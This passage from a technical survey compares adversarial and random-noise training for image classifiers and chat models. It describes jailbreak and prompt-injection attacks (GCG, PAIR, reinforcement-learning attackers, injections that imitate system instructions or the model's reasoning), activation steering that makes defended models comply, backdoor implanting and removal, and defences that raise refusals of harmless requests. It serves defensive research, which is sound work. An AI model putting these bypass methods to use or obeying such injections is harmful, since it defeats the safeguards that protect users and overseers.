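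Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, lowered it to 41.6%, although it isn't designed to fool the model. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to the length of IMDB reviews, which makes it easier to produce good and varied rewrites. On a set of shorter reviews, back-translation did about as well as training on attacks. Replacing some words with a language model's guesses, another method that doesn't target the classifier, barely helped on either set.

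Back-translation is therefore an exception to the pattern in the earlier tests, but it is quite different from random word swaps because it rewrites whole sentences while mostly keeping their meaning. The comparison also lacks an exhaustive search or a proof, so stronger attacks might change how the methods rank.

Some successful word-substitution attacks may not reveal real errors. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to judge the substitutions made by four attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the text's meaning. They also found that adding similar substitutions to the training data prevented many of the attacks, and that a further processing step reduced the success rates of leading attacks to below 5%.

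This criticism applies less to the random-token experiments, because adding ten meaningless tokens to the end of an email rarely changes whether it is spam. Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand to confirm that the original labels were still correct.

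## Random noise inside the network compared with adversarial latent perturbations

A developer can slightly change the numbers that a language model computes from a word, even though an attacker can't slightly change the word itself. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and every later layer computes new numbers, called activations. A change to any of these numbers is a latent perturbation. Developers can choose latent perturbations at random or with gradients, as they can with changes to pixels, so they can also compare noise training with adversarial training inside a network.

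### Latent adversarial training

Let f be the part of a network up to some hidden layer and g the part after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective of latent adversarial training as

minimise over θ:  sum over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ]

Ordinary adversarial training instead adds the perturbation to the input, giving g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)). Casper and colleagues use PGD to search for the worst perturbation in both cases.

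They perturb the hidden layer to fix failures that nobody has found an input for, not because they expect a real attacker to reach it. They argue that such failures may be easier to trigger there, where the network represents more abstract concepts. No real input can produce some of the perturbed activations. To limit this, they clip each activation to the range seen in the current batch.

Other models, trained on random latent perturbations with the same norm as the adversarial ones, served as a control. As with pixels, if the rest of the network is close to linear, a worst-case perturbation changes its output about √d times as much as a typical random one of the same l2 norm, where d is now the number of activations.

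Llama-2-7b-chat, the largest model in these experiments, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so an adversarial perturbation of a token is about 64 times as effective as random noise. In the image classifier, ResNet-50, the perturbation was applied to the output of the last convolutional block, which has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 values for a standard photograph, so the factor is about 317. Only an averaging step and one linear layer follow that block, so the √d ratio is exact for the difference between two class scores, apart from the clipping.

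### Unseen attacks and implanted trojans

Casper and colleagues trained each model on poisoned data to implant eight trojans (backdoors that respond to a hidden trigger). They then continued training on clean data that contained none of the triggers, using random latent perturbations, adversarial latent perturbations or ordinary adversarial training.

They repeated the training with several perturbation limits, saved each model at several points during training, and plotted performance on ordinary data against robustness. The frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures.

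On ImageNet, every model on the frontier came from latent adversarial training. Casper and colleagues used 18 unseen attacks from the collection started by Kang and colleagues, leaving out FGSM and PGD. On these attacks, latent adversarial training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its lead was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features. These figures compare improvements in area, so they don't translate directly into points of accuracy. Casper and colleagues give no such figure for random perturbations, but no model trained with them reached the frontier.

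The results were much closer for DeBERTa, a language model trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The unseen attacks were misleading texts written by people. Ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings instead of the tokens. Latent adversarial training beat it by 1.1% on unseen attacks and 1.0% on trojans among models that balanced ordinary and robust performance. At other trade-offs between the two, latent adversarial training did not always beat random perturbations.

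Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then only on desirable text, and measured how well it forgot the undesirable text. They did not test attacks on the model's input. With text from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless replies, latent adversarial training made the model forget harmful text better than ordinary adversarial training did, but was worse at removing trojans. With Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, latent adversarial training was better at removing trojans. The forgetting test was uninformative for this dataset because performance on preferred and rejected replies rose and fell together.

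The comparison somewhat favours latent adversarial training, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that gave good ordinary and robust performance, whereas standard adversarial training has no layer to choose. They also found latent training less predictable and harder to set up.

### Training that made models worse

On ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training made most of the saved models more vulnerable to the 18 unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues had found that such training helped against many of the same kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, because some of their own runs also improved. But they started from an already trained network and made only one pass through the data, so their result may not apply to networks trained on attacks from the start.

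In Llama-2-7b-chat, all three methods, including random perturbations, sometimes strengthened the trojans, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. The model became more likely to produce the implanted nonsense sentence after its trigger word, even though this training used only clean text. Resistance to one kind of perturbation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a trigger that never appears in training.

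### Noise shaped by the network's weak points

Ordinary Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, including many that hardly affect the answer. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) concentrated the noise in the directions where attacks change the activations most. They measured the difference between a layer's activations on clean and attacked images, then drew random noise with the same covariance (the same spread and correlations). They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images, adding this noise to the layer's activations.

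The tests used small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and the improved version of PGD from AutoAttack. With noise in the second convolutional layer and an ε of 0.10, accuracy was 54% for noise with the full covariance, 37% for noise without the correlations, and 26% for even noise. All three had the same average variance per activation. In the first layer, the figures were 49%, 56% and 50%, so the correlations did not help there.

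The noise didn't have to be shaped by an attack. When Preble and colleagues shaped it by measuring how activations changed under Gaussian pixel noise, the resulting networks scored 69% at an ε of 0.04 and 33% at 0.18, compared with 72% and 25% for attack-shaped noise. A likely reason is that the early layers amplify some directions far more than others, and both pixel noise and attacks change the activations in those directions.

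Noise in a hidden layer can also make an attacker's gradients unreliable, as test-time pixel noise does. The full covariance gave a much smaller advantage under Square, which uses no gradients, than under PGD. Part of the gain under PGD may therefore come from the noise weakening the attack.

### Continuous attacks on embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues tested whether training chat models on small changes to embeddings protects them against attackers who can only change tokens. They ran ten gradient steps on the embeddings of a harmful request, limiting how far each token's embedding could move. This targeted attack raises the probability of a particular harmful reply. They then trained the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under the same perturbation. They also trained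 it on ordinary conversations so that it would stay useful.

They attacked the trained models with GCG and with two attacks that write readable prompts. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The success rates were:

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
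| Gemma 2B | Embedding attacks | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | Embedding attacks | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | Embedding attacks | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |

Each test used 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The protection carried over well to GCG but much less reliably to PAIR. A variant that penalises moving too far from the original model brought all three success rates on Phi-3-mini to zero.

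The method takes far less computation than R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on GCG strings. Each training attack needs 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. But the training also made some models refuse more harmless requests. Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of harmless requests phrased like harmful ones before training and 65% afterwards.

Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the variant's training without any attack, which changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points in either direction. The perturbations therefore caused the improvement, but without a test of random noise in the embeddings, the experiment can't show how much the direction of the perturbations mattered.

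They also tried training with one-step attacks, which would normally raise the risk of catastrophic overfitting. On Gemma, this lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, to 7.5%. The rate was 17.5% for the same variant with ten steps, a difference of only four requests. They tested the one-step model only with GCG, so they could have missed a collapse that only other attacks would reveal.

As further evidence of transfer, they report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation of that size across just four models. This supports a link between the two kinds of robustness on Gemma, but four models trained in nearly the same way are weak evidence for a general rule.

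### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical account. They study a simplified, linear transformer whose prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem and one unsolved example. In training, an adversary moves the embedding of each solved example by up to ε. At test time, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them. Fu and Wang prove that

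error under attack ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The singular values σᵢ are the factors by which the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and the O notation omits constants. A larger training limit ε lowers the bound by increasing its denominator.

This can work because an input change of length ρ moves the embedding by at most σ_max · ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value. If ε is at least σ_max · ρ, the training adversary could already produce any change in the embedding that the attacker could.

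The theorem is less informative about real chat models. It gives only an upper bound, part of which doesn't shrink as ε grows, and training with a different ε also changes the singular values. It also covers gradual input changes, while an attacker on a chat model swaps whole tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size for most models. If two embeddings of average size are at right angles, the distance between them is 141% of that size. Most token swaps are therefore probably outside the range of the training perturbations, and the theorem doesn't explain why robustness extends to them.

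Fu and Wang include no random-noise control, but their model allows a rough comparison. The adversary adds a penalty proportional to ε² to the training loss. Random embedding changes of length ε would add a penalty of the same form, but about N · d times smaller, where N is the number of examples and d is the embedding's dimension. The factor d arises because a random change is rarely in the most damaging direction, and the factor N arises because random changes to different examples partly cancel. With 20 examples and 100 dimensions, the random penalty would be about 2,000 times smaller.

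In experiments on six chat models, training against embedding attacks lowered GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. The training sometimes also made answers to ordinary requests much worse. Mistral-7B's win rate against an older model on such requests fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, so some of its robustness may reflect worse answers to everything.

The theorem suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. Vicuna-7B's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could itself have preserved answer quality. Changing the strength of the new penalty had little consistent effect, so the evidence for this part of the theory is weak.

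### Targeted attacks on hidden layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the targeted attack into the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues had used untargeted attacks, which only steer the model away from the desired answer. A targeted attack steers it towards a chosen harmful reply ỹ:

minimise over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε:  L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ )

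Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once and combined this with embedding attacks. On Llama-3-8B, they compared this method with refusal training, which uses the same pairs of refusals and harmful replies but no perturbations. Prefilling attacks start the model's reply with words of agreement, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
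|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true success rates may be lower than the table shows, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Training with untargeted latent attacks worked about as well as training with targeted ones against some of the test attacks but much worse against others, so the target matters. Sheshadri and colleagues did not include random noise in the comparison, so their results don't show how much more adversarial perturbations help than random noise of the same size.

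They also removed backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers. They used preference training, which teaches a model to favour harmless replies over harmful ones, with and without latent attacks. A reward model scored the replies given after the trigger, with higher scores for safer replies. For one backdoor, the score was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after preference training with latent attacks. In another model, ordinary preference training strengthened the backdoor, but adding latent attacks removed it.

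These results are more consistent than the trojan results of Casper and colleagues, probably because the trainers knew roughly what the backdoor did. The backdoor produced harmful replies, which the latent attack also targeted. Casper and colleagues' trojans made Llama-2-7b-chat produce nonsense sentences, and nothing in training steered the model towards those sentences.

A fixed target can also make the training attacks too similar. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that real attacks lead to varied harmful behaviour, such as role-play or harmful code, while attacks with fixed targets produce much the same behaviour. Their method learns several perturbations at an early layer and measures the average shift each one causes at a later layer. It maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is the sum of the singular values of the matrix they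 form. This favours strong shifts in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

Chen and colleagues report that their method produces more varied harmful replies during training and makes the model more resistant to attacks afterwards. The methods they compare it with either optimise their perturbations or remove directions linked to refusal, and none adds plain random noise.

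Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested a simple adaptive attack that requires access to the activations. They computed the average difference r between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled it to length 1, and removed that direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − r(r · x)

After this attack, the original Llama-2-7b-chat refused 20.4% of harmful requests, a version trained on embedding attacks refused 38.1%, and one trained on untargeted latent attacks refused 16.9%. The difference between the original and latent-trained models could be due to chance, but both did clearly worse than the embedding-trained model. The latent-trained model resisted directions taken from the other models better than those taken from itself.

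Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues describe the training perturbations as noise, but PGD optimized them, so the experiment doesn't show what random noise would do.

### Random and worst-case changes to the weights

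Training can also perturb a network's weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses a worst-case change e to the weights w, while random weight perturbation uses an average:

SAM:  minimise over w:  max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + e)

random:  minimise over w:  E over e of L(w + e)

SAM approximates the maximum with one gradient step, much like a one-step attack on an image. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared the methods for use on analogue chips, whose physical errors alter the stored weights at random. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and added Gaussian noise to the weights at test time, scaled to the size of the weights. The table gives the accuracy for each method's best setting at each noise level:

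| Test noise | Ordinary training | Random weight perturbation | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

SAM did best with little noise, though its lead at a noise level of 0.03 is within the variation between runs. Random perturbation did best with more noise, and worked best when the training noise was stronger than the test noise. Strengthening SAM's perturbations in the same way made it perform worse, because they pushed the network into flat regions where the gradients were too small for it to learn well. Increasing the perturbations gradually during training helped both methods, raising SAM to 60.2% and random perturbation to 65.3% at a noise level of 0.07.

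This ranking applies only to random changes at test time, because Jacobson and colleagues did not test worst-case changes. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so by the linear estimate, a worst-case change is about 3,300 times as effective as a random one of the same length. Training with random perturbations suits a chip with large random errors, but the ranking could reverse if an attacker chose how to alter the weights.

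## Chat models trained on known attacks and tested by adaptive ones

To make chat models resist attack, developers often train them on a collection of prompts that fooled earlier models. Most of these prompts are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to answer a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping the model will follow them while it works for someone else. A fixed collection of either kind is a weak adversary because it doesn't adapt to the new model.

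Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Three trained defences

In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes a prompt, scores the target's response and builds the next prompt from the promising attempts. In the search attack, a language model uses the target's replies to rewrite earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model has five rounds to improve a prompt in each of 32 sessions, and its weights are updated to favour whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave this model the methods section of each defence's paper. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because the attacker sometimes learned to raise its score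 without achieving its goal.

Three of the 12 defences train the chat model itself. One of them, Circuit Breakers, uses a curated set of harmful text and pushes the model's activations on that text into directions at right angles to the usual ones. Ordinary attacks do badly against it. GCG succeeded 3% of the time on a Llama-3 model with this defence (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*). But the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

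StruQ trains a model on prompts that separate the user's instructions from the data it should process, so that the model learns to ignore instructions in the data. In the test, an attacker who controlled part of the data tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tried, usually with text that imitated system-level instructions.

MetaSecAlign allows the cleanest comparison, because its developers built it from a public model, Llama-3.3 70B. They trained it on pairs of replies to prompts containing an injection, to prefer the reply that followed the user over the one that followed the injection. They reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark where a model completes office and travel tasks with software tools. Nasr and colleagues ran both fixed and adaptive attacks on 80 AgentDojo scenarios:

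| Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training lowered the fixed attack's success rate by 30 points but the search attack's by only four, or about three scenarios. The median successful search attack did need 2.6 times as many queries after training. GPT-5 Mini's result, without any added defence, shows that a 0% success rate for a fixed attack can be weak evidence that a model is robust.

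Defenders can also train a separate detector to screen the model's input. Three of the detectors in the study are small classifiers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. The search attack got past two of them more than 90% of the time and past the third, PIGuard, 71% of the time. PIGuard also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

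Even the search attack missed weaknesses that people found. It succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and human competitors attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The competition had more than 500 participants, so this compares one run of a program with their combined efforts. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them.

Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where only training that optimises perturbations against the current model has given meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. But a min-max objective doesn't help much if the search inside it is weaker than the attacker's. Data Sentinel, a detector for prompt injections, was trained with such an objective, yet in their tests the reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it in every case.

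### Activation consistency training

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, report a trained defence that held up much better, at least against jailbreaks. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a rewritten version that fools the undefended model. The method makes the model's activations on the rewritten prompt match the original model's activations on the plain one:

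loss = average over pairs of Σ over ℓ and t of ‖ h(rewritten)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h[ℓ, t] is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t in the model being trained, and h₀ is the same for a frozen copy of the original model. The sum covers every layer but only the last few tokens, typically about six, which are the formatting markers just before the model's reply and are identical in the two prompts. If the original model was about to refuse the plain request, the trained model should be in nearly the same state after reading the disguised one.

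For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained other models on outputs, teaching them to answer the rewritten prompt with the original model's full response to the plain prompt, including its reasoning. Both methods used the same roughly 100 pairs, most of them made with PAIR, and 100 harmless instructions.

They then trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model. The attacker was a language model with 7 billion parameters, which practised on 15 harmful requests for about 1,800 attempts. In the final test it had 40 attempts at each of those requests and 85 new ones, and a single success counted. The table compares this attacker with fixed jailbreak prompts:

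| Model | Fixed: undefended | Fixed: activation training | Fixed: output training | Trained attacker: undefended | Trained attacker: activation training | Trained attacker: output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
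| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

On Qwen3-8B, activation training kept all of its protection against the trained attacker, though the test used only about 100 requests, so the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 4%. On Gemma, a third of the requests got through.

The adaptive attacker does not seem to have been very strong. Against Qwen3-1.7B with output training, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed prompts succeeded on 51%. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on fixed prompts, and this one had 40 tries at each request, so it should have done at least as well. When a stronger attack does worse than a weaker one, it is a sign that the test has missed something, as with the masked gradients of one-step training. Shah and colleagues also did not try any attack that uses the model's gradients.

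An attacker who has the weights may not need gradients. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations of the defended and original models to get a single direction in each layer. Adding a large multiple of this direction made the original Qwen3-8B refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the defended model comply with most of them.

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Activation training seems to settle the refusal before this reasoning starts, which probably explains its advantage over output training. When Shah and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning in favor of complying, models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output training complied.

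The same method protected much less against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, activation training lowered the success rate of fixed injections from 64.8% to 0.7%, and output training lowered it to 2.5%. Newly trained attackers then succeeded on 59.3% of test cases against the activation-trained model and 94.4% against the output-trained model, compared with 96.3% against the undefended model. Activation training therefore kept a little over half of its benefit, while output training kept almost none. On Gemma, activation training lowered the success rate of fixed injections to 2.0%, but the trained attacker succeeded at least 96% of the time.

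Part of this gap exists because the figures for fixed injections are averages over single tries, whereas the trained attacker had eight tries at each case. But eight independent tries, each with a 0.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once only about 5% of the time, so most of the rise to 59.3% comes from better attacks.

At least two differences could explain why jailbreak training held up and injection training did not. The injection attacker was a smaller model, but it made about 19,200 practice attempts, ten times as many as the jailbreak attacker. The tasks also differed. A model can learn to recognise a harmful request however a user words it, but the injected instruction in this test was harmless, and the model had to ignore it only because of where it came from.

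### A strong search over too few prompts

Most adversarial training for chat models starts from a short list of harmful requests and searches hard for perturbations of each one, in the tokens, the embeddings or the hidden layers. But a user can word one of those requests in ways that are far from anything on the list.

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a language model to rephrase harmful requests as questions about how people did something in the past. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with 20 rephrasings. The attack also worked on R2D2, even though its developers had trained it on optimised GCG strings. Success rose from 23% to 98% according to one automatic judge and from 21% to 56% according to another.

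Adversarial training on known attacks can also weaken a model's defence against translated prompts. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a toy task in which a model must never write the word "purple". A fine-tuned Vicuna model also avoided the French word for purple on 99.6% of French prompts, but this fell to 24.6% after adversarial training on optimised suffixes in English. For Llama-2-chat it fell from 98.6% to 73.3%. The adversarially trained models resisted the known suffixes every time, but when the attacker optimised new suffixes against them, the defence held 0% of the time for Vicuna and 7.7% for Llama-2-chat.

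Hu and colleagues describe these failures as a gap between two averages of the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises the average over the prompts in its training set, but safety depends on the average over all the prompts people might write. Using more attack steps brings the attack closer to the worst case for each training prompt, but doesn't help with prompts missing from the set.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, works backwards from the harmful reply. Ordinary chat models generate a reply from a prompt. A diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text, can also generate prompts that would plausibly lead to a given reply. The objective is roughly

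minimise over θ:  E over harmful replies y and generated prompts x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is a change to the prompt's embeddings and L is high when the model prefers the harmful reply to a refusal. A further term penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model.

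They also prove that the average loss on generated prompts differs from the average loss on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the two prompt distributions differ. This supports the idea behind the method but gives no practical guarantee, because nobody can measure ε for everything people might type.

They tested on 100 behaviours from a different benchmark. The results for Llama-3-8B separate the effect of wider coverage from that of a stronger search:

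| Training | GCG | PAIR | Many randomly altered copies | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks on a fixed set of prompts | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts without embedding attacks | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The last column counts a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded, including repeated sampling of the plain request. With only one of the two ingredients, 88% of behaviours remained breakable. Latent adversarial training and Circuit Breakers each left 94% breakable, and a method that combines GCG with embedding attacks left 77%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the full method left 18% breakable, compared with 75% for the method combining GCG and embedding attacks.

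These results look better than they would against a fresh attacker, because the attack that defeated the earlier defences generates prompts with the same technique that produced the new method's training data. Against the other attacks, the new method did about as well as the earlier defences. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as motivation, but the main comparison includes neither, and no attacker was trained specifically against the finished models.

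The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Among models that answered harmless requests equally often, the one trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of diffusion-generated attacks, compared with 46% for one effective prompt per behaviour and 39% for the 16 least effective. The least effective prompts failed even against an undefended model, so training on them had little to correct, as with random noise for image classifiers.

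The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B answered 66.0% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones before training and 46.4% afterwards. Training with embedding attacks on the fixed prompts had the same effect, so the wider coverage did not increase these refusals further.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) widen coverage in another way, by breaking known jailbreaks into basic skills and training on many combinations of those skills instead of on whole attacks. They report much better resistance to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, and say that covering more skills matters, as does adding more data.

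### Training with automated attackers at OpenAI

Developers of commercial models now train their own attackers and use the attacks they find to train the models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a loop for a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the injection. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it and releases the update. OpenAI still considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to keep making attacks harder.

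OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reported a larger version. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. GPT-Red made GPT-5.1 fail in 84% of scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training, compared with 13% for human testers.

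OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

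This is much closer to PGD training than to training on a fixed list, because attackers and defenders adapted to each other. But the 0.05% success rate is for GPT-Red, which supplied the training data and which OpenAI had finished training before it trained GPT-5.6. The test used new scenarios, so the model can't simply have memorised the attacks, but it may have learned GPT-Red's style of attack. The experiments by Nasr and by Shah suggest a harder test, which is to train a new attacker against the finished model. The rate is also an average over single attempts. If these were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

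### Claude models under old and new attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an outside study of three Anthropic models, compares static and adaptive attacks. It uses 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack. One family disguises a request in fixed ways, such as codes or role-play. A second rewords it once using a persuasion technique. The other two, PAIR and a tree search, rewrite the prompt repeatedly in response to the model's replies. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

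| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. The two adaptive attacks made up less than a fifth of the attempts but produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. The PAIR test on Fable 5 covered only about half of the harm categories.

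The study can't show how much of this resistance comes from training on known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards that stop the public version from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Some of the difference between models also comes from how often they reply. Fable 5 responded to 56.1% of the tree search's attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. Among prompts that got a response, the search succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

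Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. The two attacks tried on all three succeeded against it 8.19% of the time, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and with a newer attacking model, so a better attacker may explain part of the difference.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judges. One of the five judges labeled 20% of the candidate jailbreaks harmful, while the other four labeled between 58% and 67% harmful. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the first version of the study, required a majority of three judges and reported a success rate of about 11% for the best attack on Opus 4.8.

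The attacks also took fairly little effort. The tree search went only three levels deep, and most successes came within one or two rewrites. Franco used open-weight attacking models with about 30 billion parameters and did not train them against the targets. A more determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

### Why results should state the attacker's compute

Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attack took. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 100% of the time against the model it came from, but it took 37 queries to break MetaSecAlign and 14 to break the original. Query counts can also mislead, because many comparisons count one step of GCG as a single query, even though GCG runs the model on 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient in that step. With prompts of 100 tokens and replies of 250, both typical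 of the tests in *Risk Under Pressure*, that step takes about 50 times as much computation as generating one reply.

*Risk Under Pressure* therefore counts arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations to process L tokens. The paper adds up this cost for the target, the attacking model and the judge, and records how much an attack spends, on average, before it has broken half of the requests. For Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training, the results within ten steps were as follows, in trillions of operations:

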